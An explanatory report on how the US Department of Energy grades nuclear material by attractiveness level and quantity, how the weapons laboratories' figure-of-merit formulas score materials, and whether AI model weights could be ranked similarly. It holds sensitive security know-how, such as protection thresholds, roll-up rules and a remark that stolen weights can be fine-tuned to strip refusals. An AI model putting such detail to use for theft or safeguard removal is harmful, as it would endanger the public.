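# Attractiveness levels for nuclear material, and whether AI model weights can be ranked the same way

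## What does it mean to call nuclear material attractive, and what are model weights?

In nuclear security, a material's attractiveness is how useful it would be to someone who wanted to make a nuclear explosive from it. A country with nuclear weapons holds plutonium and uranium in many forms, from finished weapon parts to contaminated scrap, and it does not have enough guards or money to protect all of it as closely as the weapon parts. So the US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons complex, sorts its material into attractiveness levels from A down to E and gives the strictest protection to large amounts of the most attractive kinds.

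AI developers have a similar problem in deciding which models deserve the most protection. The core of a trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. A developer accumulates models of varying age and capability, and protecting all of them against a foreign intelligence service would be slow and very expensive.

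Before 1980, American rules typically required the same control for scrap and residues as for finished product of the same material, according to *Safeguards Material Attractiveness Level Criteria* (Jewell, Martin and colleagues, 2000). In 1980 the Department of Energy formally adopted "graded safeguards", which put the most effort into the special nuclear material that would work best in an explosive. Special nuclear material is plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, which US law controls because they can sustain a nuclear explosion. The premise of graded safeguards was that some quantities and compositions matter more to national security than others.

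### What attractiveness measures

*Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2021) defines attractiveness as "the relative utility of nuclear material for an adversary in constructing a nuclear device". Charles Bathke of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, presented it to a National Academy of Sciences committee on new reactor types. An analyst judging that utility has to consider the time and difficulty of acquiring the material, processing it, and fabricating and using a device.

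Because the definition is relative, an analyst can use it to say that one material is more useful than another, but it does not by itself set a threshold for safety. Bathke added that attractiveness also depends on the adversary's capabilities.

Jewell and colleagues had used a narrower formula two decades earlier. For them, attractiveness meant how attractive the material was as a target for theft or diversion. Apart from quantity, it depended on portability (how easily someone could get the material and carry it off) and on how easily they could convert it to a usable form. They also stated an assumption that is implicit in Bathke's wording, that the thief wants a nuclear weapon or an improvised nuclear device. A single ranking makes sense when there is only one end use, but a thief could want an AI model for any of its many uses.

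### The physical facts behind the ranking

Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Some isotopes sustain a chain reaction much better than others. Uranium-235 can split when a neutron of any speed hits it, while uranium-238 needs a fast one. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and 99.3% uranium-238, and enrichment raises the share of uranium-235.

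The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states keep civilian material out of weapons. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) classifies uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as low-enriched and uranium with 20% or more as high-enriched. High-enriched uranium is "direct use" material, which means it can be made into an explosive without further enrichment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same 20% threshold in *Highly (or High-) enriched uranium*.

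The 20% line is a conventional cutoff on a gradual scale. Bathke pointed out that enriching uranium to 5% takes about 70% of the work needed to get from natural uranium to 90%. Partly for this reason, Bathke argued that large-scale use of reactor fuel enriched beyond 5% would raise the risk of proliferation and terrorism, even though such fuel can still be below 20% and count as "low" enriched.

Plutonium barely occurs in nature. Reactors produce it by irradiating uranium fuel, as a mixture of isotopes, some of which give off a lot of heat and neutrons. The National Academies define decay heat as the heat that radioactive isotopes produce as they decay, and it makes the material harder to handle. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little of these hotter, neutron-emitting isotopes. Reactor-grade plutonium, which comes from ordinary power-reactor fuel, contains more because the fuel has spent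 longer in the reactor. The IAEA still puts both grades in the same direct-use class. Its only exception for plutonium is material that is at least 80% plutonium-238, the isotope that gives off the most heat.

Attractiveness also depends on quantity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Critical mass* defines the term as the smallest mass of fissionable material that will support a self-sustaining chain reaction. This mass depends on what surrounds the material, so the weapons laboratories compare materials by their bare critical mass, measured with nothing around them, and use it to calculate their attractiveness score, the figure of merit. Other things being equal, a material with a smaller critical mass is more attractive because a thief needs to take less of it.

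Inspectors use a different number, the "significant quantity", which the IAEA warns against confusing with a critical mass. It is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making an explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for unavoidable losses in the process. The amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium. Bathke preferred a lower threshold of 4 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233, taken from a declassified American statement, and held that every site with more than that warrants the same security posture. By that reasoning, even CAREM, a small reactor design with a thermal power of 100 megawatts, needs the same safeguards and security as a full-sized plant, because it would discharge 19 kilograms of plutonium at the end of a burn cycle.

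### State and sub-national thieves

A state that wants a bomb can use laboratories and industrial plants and spend years on the work. It may not need to steal anything, since it can divert material from its own civilian programme. A sub-national group, meaning a thief or terrorist organisation, mostly has to use what it steals in whatever form it finds it.

For planning purposes, the IAEA estimates that turning stolen or diverted material into finished metal components would take 7 to 10 days starting from plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that all the necessary facilities already exist and that the processes have been tested, which might be true for a well-prepared state but not for a terrorist group. A terrorist group may be able to use the metal but not the spent fuel.

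So anyone ranking materials has to specify which adversary they have in mind. *The Application of materials attractiveness in a graded approach to nuclear materials*, by staff of the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, focuses on terrorist groups and aims to identify the minimum security that would stop an adversary from building a device. An analyst worried about states could rank the same materials quite differently.

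### Attractiveness, protection and consequence

It is easy to slide from "attractive" to "dangerous" or "badly guarded", and the three ideas need to stay apart:

- **Attractiveness** is how useful an asset is to a thief who has it.
- **Protection** is how hard the owner has made it to steal.
- **Consequence** is how much harm follows if the thief succeeds.

A drum of natural uranium in an unlocked shed would be easy to steal but almost useless to a terrorist group trying to build a bomb. Spent fuel also has low attractiveness for such a group, but it could still cause harm if an attack on a spent-fuel store released radioactivity.

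Bathke made a security posture depend on the threat (the adversary and its capabilities), the attractiveness of the material and the consequence. The IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection take the same approach. They are still the international benchmark, according to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a working paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

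Attractiveness grades help decide how much security a material needs, so leaving existing security out of the grade avoids circular reasoning. If good locks lowered a material's attractiveness, well-guarded material would get a low grade, which would then justify removing the locks.

The boundary between attractiveness and protection is not entirely clear. Bathke counts the difficulty of acquiring the material as part of attractiveness, and Jewell and colleagues count portability, though both sound like protection. One workable approach is to count difficulties that come from the material itself, such as its bulk or radiation, as part of attractiveness, and those the owner adds, such as fences and guards, as protection.

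### Model weights

Most leading AI models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. A weight is a number that gives the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights, example after example, until the model's outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

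Most of what that money buys ends up in the weights, which is why *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on guarding them. Reproducing a model without stealing it would take the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into it. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, the structure that the developer fixed before training began, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

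Weights also have something like portability. RAND assumes that the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time) run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and stop. Weights also resemble nuclear material more than a developer's know-how does, in that they are easy to locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can isolate as discrete digital files, with the techniques behind them, which are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories.

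A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, and the developer can watch what they do and cut them off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference? (2026)* sets a stricter test, which also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

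Open release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. RAND therefore leaves public models out of its scheme, since securing particular copies of them has no value. Closed weights can also leak permanently. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which this happened to one of the most capable models of its time, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed *theft* of weights as of December 2025.

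Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might use it to make a general model better at reading radiology images. A malicious user can also use it to remove a model's refusals, which is much easier with a copy of the weights.

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. Every run takes computing power, and many recent models give better answers when they can use more of it to work on a problem for longer. How much a thief can get out of stolen weights therefore depends partly on how much computing power the thief has.

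Distillation trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This copies some of the teacher's ability without access to its weights. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Even if a developer secured its weights perfectly, others could still copy part of the model's ability through ordinary use of the product.

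### What might make weights attractive

Four properties look like candidates for an attractiveness scale. The most obvious is capability, or what the model can do. Freely available models complicate this measure, because a thief gains little from stealing what anyone can download, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the proprietary frontier.

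Ease of adaptation is most similar to Bathke's processing step. A model that refuses to help with a crime is more useful to a criminal who can easily fine-tune the refusals away. The computing power needed for inference is part of the difficulty of use, and it probably separates states from small groups more than any other factor on the list.

Resale or strategic value fits the nuclear definitions worst, because those definitions assume a thief who wants a bomb. Somebody who steals weights might want to run them, sell them, study how a competitor builds its models, or help a government catch up with a rival. The same file could be worth a great deal to one thief and almost nothing to another.

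## How does the US Department of Energy assign attractiveness levels?

The Department of Energy combines a material's attractiveness level with its quantity to find its safeguards category, from I (the strictest) to IV.

The current rules are in the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), or Order 470.7, which replaced eight older security orders on 5 August 2026. The grading rules were previously in one of those eight, the department's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), or Order 474.2A. That order defined an attractiveness level as a group of materials that reflects "the relative ease of processing and handling required" to turn them into a nuclear explosive device. Both orders apply to the department's own sites and to the contractors that run them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates commercial plants and has separate categories.

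### The Graded Safeguards Table

The Graded Safeguards Table is the same in both orders. Level A covers assembled weapons and test devices. Level B, "pure products", covers pits (the cores of nuclear weapons), other major components, ingots, and any metal that someone could recast directly. Level C, "high-grade materials", includes oxides, carbides, nitrates, strong solutions, fuel elements, alloys, and uranium fluorides enriched to at least 50%.

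Level D, "low-grade materials", includes weaker solutions, uranium fluorides enriched to between 20% and 50%, plutonium-238, and process residues that would need extensive reprocessing. Level E is everything else the department has to account for, including highly irradiated material, very dilute solutions, and all uranium with less than 20% uranium-235. These are examples, and each site should add its own.

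The thresholds below are in kilograms, and each range includes its lower figure.

| Level and material | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any | any amount | – | – | – |
| B, plutonium | 2 or more | 0.4 to 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | under 0.2 |
| B, uranium-235 | 5 or more | 1 to 5 | 0.4 to 1 | under 0.4 |
| C, plutonium | 6 or more | 2 to 6 | 0.4 to 2 | under 0.4 |
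| C, uranium-235 | 20 or more | 6 to 20 | 2 to 6 | under 2 |
| D, plutonium | – | 16 or more | 3 to 16 | under 3 |
| D, uranium-235 | – | 50 or more | 8 to 50 | under 8 |
| E, any | – | – | – | any reportable amount |

Uranium-233 has the same thresholds as plutonium. For plutonium, sites count the weight of the whole element, but for enriched uranium they count only the uranium-235 in it. Ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 50% therefore count as 5 kilograms.

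A material's attractiveness level limits how high a category it can reach, regardless of quantity. Level D material cannot reach Category I, and level E material cannot rise above Category IV. A tonne of uranium enriched to 19% contains 190 kilograms of uranium-235 and is still Category IV, while 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched metal is Category I.

Six kilograms of plutonium can fall into any of three categories, depending on its form. As metal (level B), it is Category I, at three times the level B threshold. As pure oxide powder (level C), it is also Category I because it exactly meets the level C threshold. In a weak solution (level D) it is Category III, and in highly irradiated fuel (level E) it is Category IV.

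The strictest protection starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium metal, which is a quarter of the IAEA's 8-kilogram significant quantity and half of Bathke's 4-kilogram threshold. A site therefore needs that protection before it holds enough plutonium for a weapon by either measure.

### How a site chooses the level

Sites can find the details in a technical standard, DOE-STD-1194. An earlier edition, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Materials Control and Accountability* (2011), contains a decision tree for levels B to E. The department approved the current edition, *DOE-STD-1194-2019, Nuclear Materials Control and Accountability*, in 2019. The definitions of the levels barely changed between the two, judging by the passages that Horowitz (2025) quotes from the newer one in *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security*.

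The tree in the 2011 edition works roughly like this:

1. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is level E. From 20% up to 50% it is level D, unless the uranium-235 makes up no more than 0.1% of the item's weight, in which case it is level E.
2. For plutonium, uranium-233 and more highly enriched uranium, the next step depends on whether the material is a solution or a solid. A solution is level C above 25 grams per litre, level D from 1 to 25, and level E below 1.
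3. A solid is level D if special nuclear material makes up less than 10% of its weight, and level E if the share is 0.1% or less.
4. A solid with a share of 10% or more is level C if it is a chemical compound. If it is metal, it is level B when special nuclear material accounts for more than half of both the weight and the atoms, and level C otherwise.

These percentages roughly measure how much work a thief would have to do. Level B material needs casting or another mechanical step, but no chemistry. Level C material needs a relatively small amount of chemistry, and level D material takes longer or needs a more complex process.

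The separate test for atoms matters when plutonium is alloyed with a lighter element. In one of the Department of Energy's examples, an alloy of plutonium and zirconium is 90% plutonium by weight and 77% by atoms, which makes it level B. An alloy of 60% plutonium and 40% aluminium by weight would pass the weight test, but only about 14% of its atoms would be plutonium, so it would be level C.

In another of the department's examples, uranium oxide enriched to 25% is level D. The IAEA would put the same powder in its direct-use class, together with weapons-grade metal. The department's scale separates materials within that class by how much processing they still need.

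### What can lower a level

The decision tree does not include radioactivity. Once a site has a level for the material, it can argue for lighter protection if the item gives off enough radiation. The site lists the tasks a thief would have to perform, estimates how long each would take, and adds up the dose. If that dose would probably make the thief collapse before finishing, the site may protect the item as level E.

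Weight and dilution can support the same argument when the radiation is less intense. An item counts as heavy if it weighs at least 100 kilograms and contains less than 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235. A thief would have to move several of these items, taking a further dose with each. Material counts as dilute if plutonium or uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of its weight. The site has to justify any reduction with an analysis of how it changes the risk.

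In *Graded Safeguards* (1994), Wilkey of Los Alamos and Crawford of the department's security office accepted that stronger containers or constant automated monitoring could justify relaxing some protection requirements, but not assigning a lower attractiveness level. They took the same view of material stuck in pipes and vessels. Its being hard to reach may justify less protection, but doesn't change its attractiveness.

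The 2011 standard does not quite follow this. An item's weight counts in a site's favour only if moving the item takes special tools, such as a forklift, and the site keeps them locked and alarmed. The standard therefore considers the owner's security as well as the item's 100 kilograms. The wording is also unclear about whether the attractiveness level itself falls or the site merely protects the item as if it had.

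### Adding up mixed holdings

Most sites hold material in several forms. To combine levels B and C, a site converts both into an "effective quantity" of level B material. Level B material counts in full, while level C plutonium counts for a third of its mass and level C uranium-235 for a quarter. These fractions match the ratios between the Category I thresholds, which are 2 kilograms of plutonium at level B and 6 at level C, and 5 kilograms of uranium-235 at level B and 20 at level C.

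Suppose a building contains 1.5 kilograms of plutonium at level B and 3 kilograms at level C. Each is Category II on its own. Together they make

1.5 + (3 × 1/3) = 2.5 kilograms

of effective material, which is over the 2-kilogram line, so the building is Category I. Level D material stays out of this sum. The site compares it with its own row of the table, and the stricter result applies.

The rule applies only when the level B material alone reaches Category III, which for plutonium means 0.2 kilograms. As a result, a site with more plutonium can end up in a less strict category. A site with 0.2 kilograms at level B and 5.5 kilograms at level C has an effective quantity of about 2.03 kilograms and is Category I. A site with 0.19 kilograms at level B and 5.9 kilograms at level C would have about 2.16 kilograms by the same sum, but the rule doesn't apply because its level B material is under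 0.2 kilograms. Each level is instead categorized separately, which makes the site Category II.

A site that holds both plutonium and uranium-235 works out a category for each separately and applies the stricter one. A site with 1.9 kilograms of plutonium metal and 4.9 kilograms of uranium-235 in metal would be just under both Category I thresholds and would remain in Category II. According to Jewell and colleagues, the department's 1980 order required sites to multiply the plutonium by 2.5, add the uranium-235 and compare the total with 5 kilograms. Under that rule, the same holding would have come to 9.65 kilograms and been Category I. The department dropped the rule in 1988.

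### Roll-up

A thief might also collect small amounts of material from several places until the total belongs in a higher category. The department calls this "roll-up".

The 2011 standard gives an example of three storage or processing areas inside one protected area. Each contains 199 grams of plutonium at level B, and they also contain 1,800, 1,800 and 660 grams at level C. Each area by itself is Category III, the second-lowest category. A thief who emptied all three would have 597 grams at level B and 4,260 grams at level C, or 2,017 grams of effective material. That is 17 grams over the threshold for Category I, the highest category.

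By default, a site following the standard protects its material according to the combined total. A site can avoid this by showing, through a vulnerability assessment, that roll-up is not credible, perhaps because a thief could not reach every area before guards arrived. To keep track of the totals, the site can require approval before anyone transfers material, or have its accounting software calculate the new total in advance.

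Jewell and colleagues reported in 2000 that roll-up was the hardest part of the system for sites to interpret. They blamed vague policy for inconsistent safeguards. They also thought that materials a thief could not process together should not count equally towards the total. For instance, someone stealing level D material in drums might have to return several times and combine the contents of many drums. A simple sum of the weights leaves out that effort, which is what the attractiveness level is supposed to measure.

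### Where the lines came from

The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the department, graded material by effort before the table existed. In 1961 it sorted material into "accessible", "workable" and "inaccessible" forms, depending on how hard it would be to prepare for an explosive. The commission left the scheme out of its later safeguards manuals.

The 1980 orders brought back a small part of it, with two attractiveness levels that applied only to Category I. Level A was material that a thief could use directly in an improvised device, and level B was material that needed limited processing first. The category depended only on the amount of material, so a site with a little over 2 kilograms of plutonium in a form that was hard to use could have to pay for Category I security.

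In 1987 the department set up a task force to revise its security orders. The committee for material control met with weapon engineers and threat specialists, and considered radiation, bulk, packaging and processing as well as quantity. The resulting orders of 1988 introduced the five-level table, effective quantities and the idea of credible roll-up.

Wilkey and Crawford reviewed the criteria six years later. The question had become urgent because weapons were coming back from the military faster than before, the department had no new storage facilities, and space suitable for Category I and II material was running short. They called the numerical limits in the decision tree "relatively arbitrary". The people who set the limits had chosen values that seemed reasonable, based mainly on how hard it would be to acquire enough material. Wilkey and Crawford thought a site could depart from the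 limits if it had a good justification.

They gave examples of studies that had done so. Two of them, one at Sandia National Laboratories and one at Los Alamos, covered unirradiated uranium fuel in graphite. The tree put this fuel at level C, but both teams moved it down to level D because a thief would have had to carry off a large mass of it and burn away the graphite before the usual chemistry could start. In a third study, Los Alamos staff examined plutonium metal in pieces of less than 5 grams. They lowered the pieces from level B to level C because the surfaces oxidise, so nobody could simply melt them together into one large item.

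The arbitrariness of the cutoffs matters most at the boundary between levels C and D. Level D has no Category I, and its Category II threshold for plutonium is 16 kilograms, compared with 2 kilograms at level C. For example, 6 kilograms of plutonium dissolved in 240 litres of liquid has a concentration of 25 grams per litre, which makes it level C and Category I. Adding 10 litres of water lowers the concentration to 24 grams per litre and makes it level D and Category III, although the thief's task is almost the same.

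These jumps are large and have no clear technical reason for being where they are, though any scale with a few broad grades will have some jumps. Jewell and colleagues considered the lines between A and B and between B and C clear, but wanted the department to revisit the two lower ones. The 25-gram line is still in the 2026 table. The weapons laboratories, by contrast, calculate a numerical figure of merit from a material's physical properties.

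### What Order 470.7 changed

The Department of Energy kept the table and the conversion factors in its 2026 order. It changed what follows from a category.

Under Order 474.2A, a material's category determined much of the protection it required. Sites had to keep Category I material in a "material access area" inside a larger protected area, with controlled exits and searches of everyone who left. Category IV material needed only a property protection area, the least secure kind. Where staff were processing material, they had to take a physical inventory of Categories I and II every two months, Category III every six months, and Category IV every two years. Category I and II material also required two people, or equivalent surveillance, whenever it was out of secure storage. These rules were the default for all sites, though sites could get some of them relaxed.

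Order 470.7 has no such baseline for inventories or security areas. A federal official responsible for the site approves its security plan, decides how often the site takes inventory, and accepts any remaining risk, which contractors cannot do themselves. Sites under the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons programme, still start from a common description of the threat. The rest of the department has to work out the numbers, equipment and tactics of likely attackers for each site, and set its own limits on acceptable risk.

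Two sites with the same Category I holding can therefore have quite different security. The department argues that uniform rules waste guards and money on small risks, and that local officials know better where the large risks are. This extends the reasoning behind graded safeguards. The approach also relies more on one official's judgement, and makes it harder for an outsider to infer from a category how well a site protects its material.

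The rules for roll-up have shifted in the same way. The site's federal official now decides which holdings need a roll-up analysis and how rigorous it should be, and consults a specialist committee on material risk only if the official considers it necessary. A year earlier, *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025), a Department of Energy order for a single office, used almost the same wording but required the consultation. The instructions for mixed holdings are also looser. Order 474.2A contained them, but the new order refers readers to DOE-STD-1194 without making that standard mandatory.

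The new order came amid a broader effort to cut internal rules. In June 2026, ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* reported that the department was reviewing about 80 orders to speed up work on nuclear weapons. Critics had already objected to rewritten directives for experimental reactors. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the department had replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vague standards that would be difficult to enforce. Order 470.7 is open to a similar objection on inventories, because an inspector can no longer hold a site to a fixed interval in the order and has to rely on what the local official approved.

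The old requirements will end at different times for different contractors, because each contractor is bound by the orders in its contract until the department amends it. The department took less than two weeks to amend the contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* records that Order 470.7 was added and Order 474.2A removed on 18 August 2026.

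## How do the weapons laboratories calculate attractiveness?

The Department of Energy's attractiveness levels depend mostly on how much processing a material still needs. Between 2008 and 2012, a team from the Los Alamos, Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories developed the figure of merit (FOM), which instead measures how useful the metal would be after processing.

The department had asked them to assess the products of reprocessing, which separates plutonium and other elements from spent fuel so that reactors can use them again. Supporters of several new methods said the product would be unsuitable for weapons. In 2006 Clay Sell, then deputy secretary of energy, said that one method left plutonium mixed with other elements "so that it is not attractive or usable as weapons material". *Material Attractiveness and Why It Is Important* (Bathke 2014) compares more than a dozen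 such claims with the team's calculated scores.

The team presented early results at conferences, and the American Nuclear Society published the journal version in July 2012. The abstract starts from the expectation that weapon design details will one day be common knowledge, which would make control of the material even more important.

### The first formula

Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2009), in *An Assessment of the Attractiveness of Material Associated with a MOX Fuel*, gave the main version of the score as:

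FOM1 = 1 − log10[M/800 + Mh/4500 + (M/50)(D/500)^(1/log10 2)]

- M is the bare critical mass of the metal, in kilograms.
- h is the heat it gives off, in watts per kilogram.
- D is the radiation dose rate, in rads per hour, one metre from a piece that weighs a fifth of M.

A higher score means a more attractive material. The three terms in the brackets stand for size, heat and radiation, and an increase in any of them lowers the score. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold increase in their sum lowers the score by only one point. The terms are added, so the largest one mostly determines the result, and a very hot material gets a low score even if its critical mass is small.

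In his slides on the journal version, Bathke writes the radiation term with N/10 in place of M/50, where N is the mass of the object in kilograms. The two are equal when the object weighs a fifth of M, since 0.2M/10 is M/50. The 2008 versions of the formula had no such factor. The team added it because poorer material has a larger critical mass, so a thief would have to handle more of it and its radiation should count for more.

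### How the team set the scale

The numbers 800, 4500 and 500 each come from a threshold that regulators or experts already used. The team set the numbers so that a material at one of these thresholds would score about 1.

The 800 comes from the 20% line between low-enriched and high-enriched uranium. Uranium at exactly 20% has a bare critical mass of 771.8 kilograms and gives off almost no heat or radiation, so only the first term matters. Dividing 771.8 by 800 gives 0.965, the logarithm of that is −0.016, and the score is 1.02. (The slides list it as 1.01.)

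The 4500 comes from plutonium that is 80% plutonium-238, the hot isotope used to power spacecraft. The IAEA's exemption for plutonium also begins at 80%. A bare critical mass of this plutonium gives off 4,390 watts, which makes the heat term 0.98 and the score 1.01.

The 500 is a dose rate at which the team considered an item "self-protecting", meaning that the radiation would stop a thief from carrying it off. The traditional figure was 100 rem per hour at one metre, but the team raised it after two technical reviews. The exponent, 1/log10 2, is about 3.32, which makes the radiation term exactly ten times larger when the dose rate doubles from 500 to 1,000. If radiation is the dominant term, that doubling lowers the score by one point.

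Bathke's slides give these values for some reference materials:

| Material | Bare critical mass (kg) | Heat from that mass (W) | FOM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, 20% uranium-235 | 771.8 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Uranium, 93% uranium-235 | 51.8 | 0.08 | 2.18 |
| Weapons-grade plutonium | 10.5 | 23.5 | 2.73 |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | 14.4 | 257 | 2.13 |
| Plutonium, 80% plutonium-238 | 9.7 | 4,390 | 1.01 |

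Reactor-grade plutonium scores 0.6 lower than weapons-grade, mostly because it gives off about eleven times as much heat. Its critical mass is also larger, but by less than 40%. Reactor-grade plutonium still scores about the same as highly enriched uranium.

The scale's reliability depends on its thresholds. A score of 1 is partly a convention because the 20% enrichment threshold for uranium is one. Weapons experts at Los Alamos and Livermore reviewed the formula. They agreed, though outsiders cannot check their judgement, that it leaves out some smaller factors but captures the dominant ones as well as an unclassified formula can.

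### From scores to levels

The team divided the scale into four bands and matched each one approximately to a Department of Energy level:

| FOM | Usefulness in a weapon | Attractiveness | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | preferred | high | B |
| 1 to 2 | attractive | medium | C |
| 0 to 1 | unattractive | low | D |
| below 0 | unattractive | very low | E |

Level A has no band because it covers assembled weapons.

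The scores match the department's levels only loosely. The department puts uranium enriched to 30% at level D, but its critical mass is smaller than that of 20% uranium, so as metal it scores above 1, which would put it at level C. The department also puts plutonium metal at level B and pure plutonium oxide at level C, whereas the team would give both the same score because it assumes that the adversary has already turned the oxide into metal.

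The team treated a score of 1 as the main threshold. An adversary might prefer a material that scores 2.7 to one that scores 1.5, but could build a working device from either, so the team thought both should get the same protection. Differences above 1 still matter. *An Assessment of the Attractiveness of Material Associated with Thorium/Uranium and Uranium* (Bathke, Sleaford and colleagues, 2010) says that a process whose product scores 1.1 is still better than one whose product scores 2.5.

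### A second formula for one kind of adversary

The neutrons from some plutonium isotopes, especially plutonium-240, can start the chain reaction too early, which makes the explosion weaker and harder to predict. FOM1 ignores this. The team's second formula adds a term for it:

FOM2 = 1 − log10[M/800 + Mh/4500 + MS/6,800,000 + (M/50)(D/500)^(1/log10 2)]

S is the number of neutrons that a kilogram of the material emits per second. The team took reactor-grade plutonium as its fourth standard and based the new divisor on it. A bare critical mass of the reactor-grade plutonium in the table above emits 6.75 million neutrons per second, so the new term is about 0.99 and the score falls from 2.13 on FOM1 to 0.97 on FOM2. Weapons-grade plutonium also falls, from 2.73 to about 1.9. Uranium emits so few neutrons that its score does not change.

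FOM2 is for a state that has little weapons expertise but insists on a reliably high yield. The team thought there were very few such states. FOM1 is for everyone else. That includes terrorist groups, which would be satisfied with any nuclear yield, however unpredictable, and technically advanced states, which would know how to limit the unpredictability.

*The Indian Advanced Heavy Water Reactor (AHWR) and Non-Proliferation Attributes* (Todosow, Aronson and colleagues, 2012) calculated both scores for a reactor that India was planning. The plutonium in its spent fuel scored 1.84 on FOM1 and 0.29 on FOM2. For an export version, the fresh uranium, enriched to 19.75%, scored 1.00 on both. The two scores are easy to confuse. Todosow and colleagues based their conclusions on FOM1, but at one point they described the spent fuel's plutonium as having low attractiveness, which is true only on FOM2.

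The team recommended FOM1 for all analysis of safeguards and physical protection, and used it alone in its 2010 study of thorium and uranium fuel cycles. FOM1 never gives a lower score than FOM2, so it is the more cautious choice when nobody knows who the thief will be.

### What the team found

The best-known result is about "denaturing", which means making plutonium unattractive for weapons by adding an unhelpful isotope. Bathke and colleagues found that plutonium would have to be about 80% plutonium-238 to become unattractive on FOM1, but only 8% on FOM2. Plutonium from spent fuel already contains up to 8% plutonium-238, depending on how long the fuel was in the reactor. The team knew of no sustainable source of plutonium with close to 80%.

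Both figures follow largely from the divisors in the formulas. The team set the heat divisor so that plutonium with 80% plutonium-238 would score about 1. In FOM2, the neutron divisor already puts typical reactor-grade plutonium near 1, so a little plutonium-238 is enough to push the score below 1. Anyone who doubts the 80% figure therefore has to dispute the original standard, because the calculation adds almost no independent support.

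The results on dilution rely more on calculation. The team found that a mixture of uranium and plutonium from typical spent fuel, cooled for ten years, had to be about 80% uranium before it scored below 1. Areva, the French nuclear company, had initially claimed that a half-and-half mixture from its process was unattractive. Sell's UREX Plus mixture, which combines plutonium with heavier elements, needed about 75% uranium to score below 1.

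Even then, dilution works only against an adversary who cannot reprocess the material. Chemistry can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 gives more lasting protection because they are the same element, and separating them takes enrichment. The team's scores do not account for an adversary purifying a mixture later.

Another proposal was to burn the plutonium in reactors as mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Doing this once consumes about 30% of the plutonium but barely changes the score of what remains. The score fell from 2.49 to 2.23 for plutonium from lightly used fuel, and from 1.99 to 1.87 for plutonium from heavily used fuel. The team called the remaining plutonium still highly attractive, although 1.87 is only medium by the team's own bands.

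Thorium fuel did no better, because reactors turn thorium into uranium-233, which scores nearly as high as weapons-grade plutonium. India's reactor designers argued that uranium-232 contamination would make the material resistant to proliferation because it leads to strong radiation. Todosow and colleagues calculated that the contamination lowered the score only from 2.69 to 2.55.

The team concluded that there was no "silver bullet", because none of the fuel cycles it examined would justify weaker international safeguards or physical protection. Bathke lists preventing reductions in existing requirements among the project's goals, so this was, in a sense, the conclusion the team wanted. That is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, especially the choice of FOM1, though it does not make the calculations wrong.

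### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

The idea of denaturing plutonium is almost as old as the bomb. In April 1946, *Time* magazine said that denatured material would be militarily harmless. Later researchers tried to calculate how much plutonium-238 denaturing would take, and most of their estimates were far below 80%.

Heising-Goodman (1980), in *Plutonium Denaturing*, calculated that 5% plutonium-238 by weight would be enough to protect reactor-grade plutonium. Kessler (2007), in *Plutonium Denaturing by 238Pu*, examined whether 6 to 8% would make it proliferation resistant, on the grounds that the heat would make a device unworkable. In Japan, Sagara, Saito and colleagues proposed in 2005 to breed the extra plutonium-238 inside reactors from other heavy elements, and Saito later described plutonium containing at least 6% plutonium-238 as resistant. Chang (2008), in *Enhancing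 BWR Proliferation Resistance Fuel with Minor Actinides*, a paper from the Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, also treated a higher share of plutonium-238 as a gain in resistance.

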